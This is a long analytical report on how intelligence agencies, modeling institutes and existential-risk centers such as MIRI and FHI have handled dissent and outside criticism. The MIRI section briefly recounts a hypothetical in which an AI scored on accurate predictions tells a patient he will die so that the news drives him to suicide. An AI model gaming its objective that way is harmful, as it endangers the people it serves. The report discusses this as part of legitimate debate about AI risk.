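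Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried a more realistic task, with informants of varying reliability and evidence described in words like "likely". Their 227 participants, Canadian graduates rather than analysts, judged whether graffiti was by a gang member or a street artist. Those who used the method judged no more consistently than those who didn't. They also tended to treat evidence that favored neither side as if it favored one.

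In the British experiment, only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Defenders of the method can cite this in its defense, but an organization's results will depend on how its analysts actually use the method. Dhami and colleagues also argue that a technique that fails on a tidy puzzle is unlikely to succeed on a messy real problem.

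That argument is convincing for weighing evidence but less so for generating hypotheses, because the British analysts received all four hypotheses at the start. The problem on Iraq was that analysts had barely considered that there might be no weapons. A method that got them to write that possibility down might have been worth using even if its scoring rule was poor, but neither experiment tested this.

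### Team B

The best-known rival team began with a complaint that US intelligence agencies underestimated the Soviet threat. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, proposed that a second group of experts assess the same evidence as the agencies' analysts. CIA director William Colby resisted the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it in 1976.

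There were three outside teams. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles and another studied Soviet air defenses. Both caused much less controversy than the third, which studied Soviet strategic aims and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense. Team B's report acknowledged that the organizers had deliberately chosen people known to take a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

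Team B concluded that the Soviet Union wanted strategic superiority and was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the estimates had overstated its interest in deterrence. The team thought the agencies had counted weapons carefully but neglected Soviet doctrine and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

Many of Team B's specific claims did not hold up. The team expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. It found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway, a way of reasoning that keeps analysts from learning from a failed search. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, concluded after the records became public that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong, and that its corrections always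 made the threat look larger.

A 1989 CIA review found that every major official estimate from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernize their strategic forces. Team B pushed the agencies toward higher estimates when they needed lower ones.

Pipes continued to defend the exercise, arguing that it had exposed a habit of projecting American thinking onto Soviet leaders, and that Soviet military writings did discuss how to fight and win a nuclear war. The complaint that the agencies were complacent had some basis, since they had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. But in interviews published in 1995, former Soviet officers and officials described leaders who were much more afraid of nuclear war than Team B had supposed. Pipes also credited the team with making the official estimate of December 1976 gloomier, but this is evidence of the team's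 influence rather than its accuracy.

The larger problem was how the organizers had chosen the team. The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 1978 that Team B had made some valid criticisms, but that its membership had largely determined the outcome. A panel of pessimists will probably write a pessimistic report whether or not the danger is growing, so readers learn little from its conclusion that they couldn't have guessed from its membership. The organizers could have learned more by adding a team of people who thought the estimates were too alarming, and by asking every team for dated forecasts that someone could score later.

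### The Israeli devil's advocate unit

Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, has a permanent devil's advocate unit because of the October 1973 war. Before the war, Aman believed that Egypt would not attack until it had a stronger air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Aman explained away the signs of war until the morning of the invasion.

The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed the failure partly on Aman's dominance over intelligence assessments. It recommended an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a stronger research unit in the foreign ministry and a new analysis unit in Mossad, the foreign intelligence service. In *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, Roll (2025) reports that most of the commission's recommendations did not lead to lasting change. Zvi Zamir, who ran Mossad in 1973, blamed this on Aman's resistance and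 on ministers who did not want the prime minister to gain more power over intelligence.

The commission also recommended a devil's advocate unit, according to Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024). The unit, called Ipcha Mistabra, survived, probably in part because it was part of Aman and took power away from nobody. But it shrank, and Hanauer and Connell describe its recent staff as one civilian employee and a few reservists. Aman also had a channel called "Different Opinion", which was supposed to carry dissenting assessments to senior officers whatever the author's rank.

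By 2023 Israeli leaders shared another reassuring belief, that Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting and that fear of retaliation would deter it. The head of the devil's advocate unit reportedly challenged this belief four times between September 21 and 27, shortly before the October 7 attack, in two papers, at an annual intelligence meeting and in a discussion with the head of Aman. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* quotes him as arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery.

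This account comes from an Israeli television report about a letter that the officer wrote on December 3, two months after the attack, and the original papers are not public. Hanauer and Connell repeat it, but their study relies heavily on press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm it. The quoted warning gives no date and does not describe a mass invasion. Israel had fought three short conflicts in Gaza since May 2021, and although Hamas had stayed out of the last of them, forecasting another confrontation was not especially bold.

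Junior staff had much more specific information. For over a year the military had held a copy of a Hamas plan, known as Jericho Wall, for an invasion much like the one that took place. In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that a Hamas exercise had closely followed this plan. Her superiors reportedly called the scenario "totally imaginative". An intelligence document from the weeks before the attack described Hamas's intention to take 200 to 250 hostages, and Hamas took 251. Soldiers monitoring the border cameras also reported rehearsals and people studying the fence with maps. One commander reportedly threatened a soldier with a court-martial if she kept talking about this "nonsense".

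It is unclear how far up these warnings went. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding 2024) describes two accounts. Junior staff in Unit 8200 said that they had alerted senior officers, who ignored them. Military sources said that the unit had not drawn clear conclusions or sent its document to the most senior officials. They also said that a junior officer who recognized the document's importance on October 1 discussed it only with other junior people. Both accounts could be true if they concern different warnings. If the second is right, part of the failure was that the dissent channel went unused.

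The military published findings from its own inquiry in February 2025. According to Roll's summary, the inquiry concluded that Aman had failed to use available contrary evidence to question the belief that Hamas was deterred. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports the inquiry's findings that nobody had challenged the assessment of Hamas for years and that nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?"

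This is hard to reconcile with the four reported warnings. The officer may have overstated how widely he circulated them. Or everyone may have received them and nobody regarded them as a real challenge, which would reflect worse on the unit than if it had stayed silent. Tamir Hayman, a former head of Aman, said the inquiry explained what had happened but not why.

### Why did the warnings have no effect?

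People may discount assigned dissent because it is assigned. Nemeth's experiments support this, particularly the condition in which everyone knew the advocate believed the argument. But the sergeant and the border soldiers were sincere, nobody had asked them to disagree, and their superiors dismissed them too. Something else must have contributed to those dismissals, such as their low rank, the fact that most of the border soldiers were women, or the strength of the belief they were questioning. Hanauer and Connell doubt that even a much larger devil's advocate unit would have persuaded the leadership.

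Another explanation is that an objection carries little information if it comes from a unit that always objects. A reader can update on an objection as follows:

$$\text{new odds that the assessment is wrong} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{objection if wrong})}{P(\text{objection if right})}$$

Suppose an official thinks there is a 2% chance that an assessment is wrong. If the dissent unit objects to every assessment, its objection should leave that estimate at 2%. If the unit objects to 80% of wrong assessments and only 10% of right ones, an objection is eight times as likely when the assessment is wrong, so the official's estimate should rise to about 14%. That would be enough to justify some precautions on a border.

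This calculation covers only the fact that the unit objected. The unit's reasons could still be informative, but a busy official who expects a routine objection may not read them. Wyss, a strategy researcher writing in CTC Sentinel (2024), notes that a devil's advocate will presumably be wrong most of the time and that the role can turn into a ritual.

False alarms also make people discount sincere critics. Wyss cites some reports that Hamas had planned to attack at Passover in April 2023 but called it off after noticing Israeli preparations. The Israeli military then treated the warning as a false alarm. If the reports are right, a correct warning made the next one less believable.

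A lack of information doesn't easily explain Nemeth's results. Her advocates had no history of false alarms, and in one condition the participants knew that the advocate was sincere. So assigning someone to dissent seems to do some harm in itself, at least to how people think about a problem. It is unknown whether it also affects how much senior officers believe a warning.

The unit's archive would help settle the question. Researchers could count how often the unit objected, how often it was right and how often an assessment changed as a result. If it objected to nearly everything, officials had good reason to pay it little attention in September 2023. If it objected rarely and was often right, officials were ignoring useful evidence, and the case for a prejudice against assigned critics would be much stronger. Researchers could also compare the unit's record with that of the "Different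 Opinion" papers, which were written by volunteers.

An experiment could better separate the explanations. Researchers would ask intelligence officers to estimate the probability of an attack before and after reading the same warning. Half would be told that the warning came from a devil's advocate unit, and half that it came from an analyst who had volunteered it. Within each half, some would be told that the source objects to one assessment in ten, and others that it objects to nine in ten. If assignment is the problem, the volunteer's warning should change the estimates more, even when both sources object equally often. If constant objection is the problem, warnings from the source that objects less often should change the estimates more, whether or not the source was assigned. Another version could test how much rank matters by putting a sergeant's name on some copies and a general's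 on others.

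## What did outside criticism change at forecasting and modeling institutes?

Outside critics don't need a manager's permission to disagree, but they often can't see how an institute reached its results, and the institute can ignore them. Three disputes from the 1970s and 1980s ended differently. A rival group reran the model behind *The Limits to Growth* and got a reply but no retraction. A scientist at an energy institute in Austria showed that its computer models contributed very little to its results, and his colleagues told him that everybody already knew this. A committee appointed by the US nuclear regulator found that a famous study of reactor accidents had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary four months later.

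### A rival group's book

*The Limits to Growth* met with a lot of scorn in 1972, and some of it would not have helped a modeler find a mistake. According to an online history of the book, the economist Wilfred Beckerman called it "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense", and economists at Columbia University compared it to the programmers' maxim "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

Cole and his colleagues at the University of Sussex examined World3 and an earlier world model by Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer whose methods the World3 team had used. A British research council and the Leverhulme foundation funded the work. The group published its results in 1973, as *Thinking about the Future* in Britain and *Models of Doom* elsewhere. Forrester had printed his equations in full, so anyone with a computer could rerun his model. The complete documentation of World3 did not come out until 1974, but the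 Sussex group had enough of it to run that model too.

One of the Sussex group's main objections was that the MIT team, in several runs, had added better technology as a single improvement, for example by cutting the resources needed per unit of output to a quarter. The group argued that technology improves a little every year. When they added steady progress to the parts of the model that lacked it, they could put off the collapse indefinitely.

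A simplified example with one resource shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose reserves would last $N = 250$ years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate $g$ of 4% a year along with output. The reserves then last

$$T = \frac{\ln(1+gN)}{g}$$

or about 60 years. Better technology changes the answer as follows:

| Resources needed per unit of output | Years until reserves run out |
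|---|---|
| No change | 60 |
| One cut to a quarter, then no change | 93 |
| Falls 3% a year | 125 |
| Falls 5% a year | Never |

In the last case, resource use per unit of output falls faster than output grows, so total use shrinks by 1% a year. All future use adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's rate.

The Sussex group printed the MIT team's reply in the same book. The MIT team complained that the critics had offered no alternative model of how growth and resources interact, and had not said which technologies or social changes would allow growth to continue. The team also thought it unsafe to assume that technology would keep improving fast enough, since new technology costs money and takes time to spread.

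Both sides had a point. The rerun showed that the collapse depended on an assumption about technology, not just on the planet being finite. But in the example above, improving by 5% a year for a century means getting well over a hundred times as much output from each ton of material, and rerunning a model can't show whether that is possible. Later comparisons with data haven't settled the argument either.

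The MIT team kept its main conclusion. Later editions included technologies that improve by a few percent a year, but with costs and delays, and some of those runs still ended in collapse. The Sussex group had asked for something close to this, but the change took about twenty years and may not have been a response to the critics.

### A critic inside the institute

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Between 1973 and 1980, more than 140 of them spent over 225 person-years studying the world's energy supply. Their report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), contained two scenarios for 1980 to 2030, one with high economic growth and one with low. Wolf Häfele, who led the program, gave many speeches about its "robust" conclusions. One of these conclusions implied that the world would have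 to build a nuclear power plant every few days for 50 years.

The scenarios came from three linked computer models. The first projected how much energy people would need, the second found the cheapest way to supply it, and the third calculated the effects on the economy. According to the documentation, the analysts passed results among the models several times until the results were consistent.

Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to study the models, but he became suspicious of them and stopped his original project to investigate. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin, 1983), he treats the three models as a black box and tries to reproduce their output from their input with a hand calculator, working from a 570-page volume of documentation and the final computer printouts.

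For oil in the region made up mostly of Western Europe, Japan and Australia, he proceeded like this:

1. The input data divided the region's oil into three categories, costing about $12, $20 and $26 a barrel, and gave the amount in each.
2. The input data also set a ceiling on how much oil the region could extract in each five-year period. Keepin assumed that it would always extract the maximum.
3. He used up the cheapest oil first, which took until some time between 2020 and 2025, and then moved on to the next category.
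4. The input data set another ceiling on imports, and he assumed that the region would import the maximum.

The result matched the published scenario almost exactly, and he got similar matches for gas, coal and uranium. The low-growth scenario matched nearly as well, so the matches weren't just a result of high growth pushing the energy system to every limit. The supply projections were therefore mostly the analysts' own assumptions about how much fuel each region could produce or import.

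Keepin also found that small changes in cost could greatly change the results. The supply model always used the cheapest option until it reached a limit. If electricity from one kind of plant costs 100 and from another costs 102, such a model adds as many of the first kind as its limits allow. If the first price rises to 103, it switches to the second. Keepin traced the large role of breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume, to a 2% cost advantage that began 25 years in the future, though nobody can predict energy costs that precisely.

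He limited his criticism to the supply scenarios. He wrote that many of the 140 scientists had nothing to do with them, and that some strongly disagreed with how the energy group had produced them.

### "Everybody knew"

In *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (1983), Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science who was leading another project at the institute, described how colleagues reacted. They treated Keepin as a bright but naive young man who had worked hard to discover what everyone in the field already knew. They also said the models had been only a minor part of the study.

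Wynne checked the claim that everybody knew the models were trivial against what the energy group had published about them and what other experts believed. He found that the published descriptions contradicted the claim and that Keepin's findings surprised some outside experts. The scenarios took up 300 of the main report's 850 pages and half of its executive summary.

He also explained that the loop had been confused with true iteration, in which a fixed rule corrects the model's input based on its output and anyone can repeat the process. At IIASA, the analysts looked at the output, changed the input by hand if they were dissatisfied, and ran the model again. This can be sensible, but it does not remove the analysts' biases, because they decide when the answer looks right.

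The internal review that Wynne describes was mostly informal. Before his paper appeared, the energy group had answered Keepin only in colloquia, meetings and letters. Wynne argued that specialists in an established science know each other's methods well enough to keep exaggerated claims in check without publicity. The energy study crossed so many fields that it had no such community. However, the institute published both men's criticisms in its own series of working papers. Keepin's *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* also appeared in the journal Policy Sciences in 1984.

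### The modelers' answer

Häfele and his colleague Hans-Holger Rogner replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984). They said Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the models, which the group had used to keep a huge amount of data consistent and had never meant as forecasting tools. They argued that the answers looked obvious only because others had already painstakingly estimated how much coal each region could mine, ship and unload, and wrote that "there is nothing easier than a solved problem." They called the analysts' informal judgment "a virtue, not a vice" and denied ever having claimed that the loop was formally closed.

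Häfele and Rogner also found a mistake in Keepin's work. He had claimed that in North America's low-growth scenario, nuclear power would disappear by 2030 if it cost 16% more and the limit on coal rose by 7%. They found that the 7% referred to the total over 50 years. His annual limit for 2030 was 2,788 units instead of 2,000, an increase of almost 40%. When they reran the model with a limit that was 7% higher, which took about five minutes, nuclear power did not disappear.

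But their rerun supports Keepin's broader point. When costs rose by 16%, nuclear electricity in 2030 fell by two-thirds, from 491 to 160 units, and the amount from breeder reactors fell from 301 to 37. With Keepin's higher coal limit, only 17 units of nuclear electricity remained. A scenario this sensitive to costs is a poor basis for a robust conclusion about how many reactors the world needs.

The defense based on consistency is more convincing. Keepin had argued at the institute that coal could replace nuclear power in the region that included Western Europe if nuclear costs rose slightly. Häfele and Rogner pointed out that coal there was already at its limit. A model is useful for catching such errors, but it can't show that the limits are right. If the analysts' judgment determined the results, readers needed to know whose judgment it was and what it was based on.

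The energy group did not retract its scenarios. By the time the rebuttal appeared, the study was over and Häfele had moved to a research center in Germany, so the institute had little left to stop or revise. Its researchers kept developing the supply model. Leo Schrattenholzer, who had worked on that model, wrote in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992* that other authors still cited the study as a negative example.

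Building a plant every four days would have added about 4,500 reactors in 50 years. The world now has a little over 400 in operation, and very few are breeders. Häfele and Rogner could fairly answer that a scenario is not a forecast, but policymakers who had heard the conclusions described as robust had reason to expect them to hold up better.

### A review with a mandate

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission began studying how likely serious accidents were at nuclear power plants, partly to advise Congress on a law about accident liability. Nobody had attempted such a study on this scale. Stephen Hanauer, a safety official, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

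No large commercial reactor had ever melted down, so the study team, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, had to estimate the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of smaller failures. An event tree traces what could happen after an initial problem, such as a broken pipe, while a fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes. Engineers then estimate the probability of each step and combine these estimates.

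The hard part is deciding which failures are independent. If two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if one in ten of each pump's failures comes from something that disables both, such as a fire, both will fail together about once in 1,000.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation, released the final study in October 1975. Its press release put the chance that someone living near a plant would be killed in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. Critics attacked the report, and Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the commission with misgivings, especially about the executive summary. In 1977 the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. It included past critics and defenders of the study,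 as well as people who had not been involved.

The group spent a year taking testimony, with full cooperation from the commission's staff. Its findings appear in the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The members thought the method was sound, but they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The study had claimed that its results were accurate to within a factor of five, and the members were sure that these error bounds were "greatly understated".

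One example concerned the chance that three neighboring control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion attempts ($10^{-12}$). If all of them failed on 1% of the occasions when one did, the probability would be one in a million ($10^{-6}$). The study team took the geometric mean:

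$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

An ordinary average would have given about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, 500 times as high. Nobody had a good reason to prefer either average, and the lower figure was absurd to begin with. The group wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

Another example came from the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which disabled several safety systems at once. Four relief valves failed after five and a half hours, and the study team calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. The team's formula treated the failure as random, but the valves had run out of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues noted that by the same reasoning, a car that goes 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

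The group also criticized how the study team had handled earlier reviews. The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and readers had to go from one appendix to another to trace a calculation. Some of the commission's staff had developed what the group called a "siege mentality" and defended calculations that could not be justified. The executive summary, the most widely read part, gave too little attention to the uncertainty and to harms other than early deaths, such as later cancers.

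The group did not agree on everything. In a footnote, the physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the upper limit implied by operating experience.

### What the regulator changed

On January 18, 1979, the commission accepted the findings. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the executive summary. The commission also said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

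The accompanying instructions required the staff to send the critique to everyone known to have received the study, and to attach it to any new copies they distributed. The staff also had to check which past licensing decisions had relied on the study's numbers and, by June 30, write proper procedures for using risk estimates. The commission kept the method and supported using it more widely, especially for comparing different kinds of accidents.

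Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators, who misread the situation, reduced the emergency cooling. Lewis's group had praised the study for identifying small leaks and human error as important dangers, and had complained that the commission was giving them too little priority. The commission had corrected its public statements before the accident but hadn't had time to change how it worked.

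The study's central estimate was about one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Light-water reactors, the type it covered, have since run roughly 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, so the estimate implies an average of 0.75 meltdowns over that time. There have been four, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima in 2011. If all four had been independent, the estimate would put the chance of four or more below 1%. But a single tsunami caused the three at Fukushima, so there were two separate accidents, and the estimate puts the chance of two or more at about 17%.

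Experience suggests that the true rate was higher than the central estimate, but it does not clearly refute that estimate. Experience is also an imperfect test, because the study team had analyzed only two American reactors in detail and plants changed after 1979. Fukushima vindicated the group's warning about shared causes much more clearly, because a calculation that treated the three reactors as independent would have made the disaster look almost impossible.

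### Why the third review had more effect

Access to documentation explains part of the difference. Dennis Meadows of the *Limits to Growth* team had also criticized IIASA's models in 1981, before Keepin's work, but he lacked the detailed documentation. Keepin could compare the input and output line by line, so the energy group could hardly deny that they matched. Published documents also have to be clear enough to follow, as reviewers of the reactor study found.

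A duty to respond to criticism is a limited check, because the people who wrote a report usually judge their own answers. The reactor study's staff received more than 1,800 pages of comments on their draft and published responses. Lewis's group, which the commission had asked to assess both the comments and the responses, found that the staff had ignored or evaded some good points. Neither the Sussex group nor Keepin had a third party to assess their criticisms and the responses.

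The most important difference was probably that someone with authority wanted an answer. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had published a critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*, in 1977, but the commission withdrew its endorsement only after its own review group had reported. Udall's committee could question the commissioners, who could give orders to the staff. Nobody had similar power over the MIT team, and no government had to approve IIASA's scenarios before Häfele promoted them.

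People on the industry's side also thought the study was overconfident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average results were probably 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. When reviewers disagree about the direction of an error but agree that the stated uncertainty is too small, an institute can widen its error bounds without waiting for an accident to show who is right.

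Most institutes that study speculative risks have no regulator, but a funder can play a similar role. In 2012, for example, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticized the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk organization.

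## How have existential-risk centers dealt with dissent and criticism?

Existential-risk centers often invite criticism and answer it at length, but there is little evidence that the criticism has changed their main conclusions. The Singularity Institute admitted many of the organizational failings that a potential donor described in 2012, and it improved. The donor came to share the institute's view that AI was dangerous. Two researchers who criticized the whole field in 2021 said senior colleagues had tried to stop them. In 2023 a major funder paid for skeptical essays about AI risk but announced no change in its position.

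### A potential donor's critique

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, published a critique explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted to ensure that an AI much more intelligent than people would have goals compatible with human values. Karnofsky wrote the critique because people kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute. He posted it on Less Wrong, a forum popular with the institute's supporters, because he expected everyone who was interested to see it there.

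He had three main objections to the institute's theory:

- An extremely powerful AI would be dangerous even if its designers had tried hard to give it good goals. Suppose 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the design. Karnofsky still put the chance of disaster above 90%.
- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent" that acts to achieve goals. Karnofsky thought people could build a "tool" instead, which would work out an answer and display it, as Google Maps displays a route.
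- The institute's scenario was very specific. He thought there was more than a 90% chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

Karnofsky also complained that the institute avoided feedback. It had few goals that outsiders could check, and its supporters tended to explain disagreement by assuming that other people were less rational. He suggested that it develop something commercially useful to test whether its staff were as capable as they believed. A successful product would have been evidence of general competence, but only weak evidence that they could predict how a superintelligent machine will behave.

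The institute's finances were easier to judge. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of its budget for the year.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft of the critique and told Karnofsky that its complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken in ways that the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky quoted this response at the top of his post and counted it in the institute's favor.

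Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, then wrote long replies on the same forum. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its staff had often overestimated their own rationality. He said that at least three staff members now checked the bank accounts regularly, and that the institute had won court judgments against two former employees over the theft.

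Yudkowsky conceded much less. He argued that a tool powerful enough to find plans people could not think of would also produce plans people could not check. Its designers might also choose the wrong way to score its answers. If they rewarded accurate predictions, for example, it might tell a patient that he would soon die, because the news would drive him to suicide and make the prediction true. Yudkowsky also pointed out that many prominent AI researchers had proposed solutions, and hardly any had proposed Karnofsky's. He therefore thought it unfair to treat the institute's silence about tools as negligence.

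It is hard to say how much the critique changed. Muehlhauser had joined the institute in September 2011, and many of the reforms were under way before Karnofsky posted. But Karnofsky had raised some of the same complaints in an interview with the institute in 2011, so his earlier criticism may have helped. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists later meetings about MIRI's strategy, in 2013 and 2014. (Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the foundation that grew out of GiveWell and that Karnofsky helped lead.) In 2013 the institute took its present name, gave up its annual conference and concentrated on mathematical research.

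### The critic changes his mind

Karnofsky's views changed more than the institute's theory did. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he listed the importance of risks from advanced AI as one of the three. He gave his reasons in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he had given a lot of weight to the shortage of endorsements from AI experts. He assumed they had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to write down. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or worried about seeming unserious. These colleagues didn't necessarily have a specific reason to dismiss the danger.

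The biggest surprise came in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents to argue against the book.

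He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise, so the silence of experts had told him very little. Experts are often silent both about ideas they have refuted and about ideas they have never thought about.

This is a good example of someone learning from a failed prediction, but some of Karnofsky's other reasons are harder to assess. He wrote that as he came to think better of the effective altruism community, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, he became more inclined to trust arguments associated with it. He may have learned that its members reasoned carefully, and he may also have absorbed the views of people he liked, as anyone might. Neither outsiders nor the person whose mind has changed can easily tell these apart.

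Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with improving its operations, particularly its focus. In 2016 the foundation gave MIRI $500,000 despite doubts about its research, and in 2017 it committed $3.75 million over three years. By becoming a funder, Open Philanthropy stopped being one of MIRI's best-informed outside critics.

### Private research and public debates

In November 2018 MIRI made it much harder for outsiders to criticize its new work. Nate Soares, then its director, announced that MIRI would keep each new result private unless it had a specific reason to release it. He worried that some results could help others build dangerous AI sooner. He also wanted researchers to explore ideas without having to explain them to the public.

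The worry was reasonable if the research was as powerful as MIRI hoped, but secrecy also kept outsiders from checking whether it was, so donors had to rely on the judgment of the people doing the work. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the private research it had started in 2017 had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. The admission was candid, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the ideas had been bad from the start or whether another group could have made them work.

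MIRI was much more open about its general views. From November 2021 it published long conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who thought he was too pessimistic, including Richard Ngo of OpenAI and Paul Christiano, who ran another AI safety research group. Readers could follow the whole argument and see which objections Yudkowsky answered. However, these critics already thought that AI might cause a catastrophe, and mostly argued with him about how hard it would be to prevent one and how suddenly AI would improve.

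The debaters' views did not become much closer. Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble even finding a near-term event they disagreed about. They eventually settled on whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, which favors Yudkowsky's estimate by a factor of at least two. This is modest evidence about a much larger disagreement, but more than most debates about speculative risks produce.

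### How the Future of Humanity Institute worked

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 as a three-year project, and it lasted until Oxford closed it in 2024. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there for most of its history, describes how it worked in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He acknowledges that his account is neither complete nor unbiased.

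FHI had very little formal structure, and most of its meetings were for discussing ideas or presenting research rather than planning. This probably made disagreement easy in the early years, when it had a director and three other salaried researchers, who could raise objections in casual conversation. At its peak it had about 40 staff, and a junior researcher could no longer count on being heard. Nobody was required to write down an objection or answer one. Sandberg thinks the institute partly failed to replace its informal structure as it grew, though he doesn't discuss dissent specifically.

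FHI gave new researchers contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30% of them. Oxford made it nearly impossible to fire anyone, so short contracts let the institute take chances on unusual people. But they also gave staff a reason to please whoever decided on extensions.

A mild preference for people who fit in could have had a large effect on who stayed. Suppose 30% of new researchers doubt the institute's main ideas, and 15% of these doubters get an extension, compared with 36% of everyone else. About 30% of all the new researchers then get an extension, and doubters make up only 15% of those who stay. After a second round at the same rates, they make up about 7%. The managers might never notice that they were favoring people who agreed with them. Sandberg gives no figures on who left or what they believed, so it is unknown whether this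 happened.

FHI also tried to shelter its staff from ordinary academic pressures. In its first years it depended on grants that required conventional output, and between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters. Sandberg admits that some of this work was less relevant to its mission. Later, large grants from Open Philanthropy let its researchers choose topics more freely.

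Shelter from academic pressure let researchers study subjects that most academics considered silly, including the dangers of advanced AI. But it also meant they had less need to satisfy journal referees, who are among the few critics an author can't ignore. FHI voluntarily made up for some of this. When AI researchers doubted that AI safety involved any real science, its staff began publishing regularly at AI conferences, where skeptics could review their work.

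The clearest example of published dissent at FHI is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology. Many of his colleagues pictured advanced AI as an agent with goals of its own. Drexler argued that companies could get most of the benefits from a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job. Karnofsky had made a similar argument about tools in 2012 and later stopped relying on it. Both sides can find support in later developments, since companies first released language models that mostly answered questions and then turned them into agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

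FHI published Drexler's report under its own name, which is a point in its favor. But Drexler was famous and had been there since 2011, so his experience is weak evidence about how the institute treated junior staff who disagreed.

Sandberg mentions some FHI forecasts that turned out well, such as the biosafety team's warning in early 2020 that staff should prepare to work from home. He also writes that progress in AI has to some extent vindicated the decision to study it early. But he does not score any of the forecasts, and without a list that includes the misses, readers can't tell how good the institute's judgment was.

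FHI researchers also argued for deferring to colleagues when any one member of a group could cause harm by acting alone, a problem they called the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten people each know how to make a dangerous virus, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publishing the method is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Bostrom, Sandberg and a colleague concluded that in such cases people should follow the group's judgment or, preferably, set up an institution to coordinate the decision.

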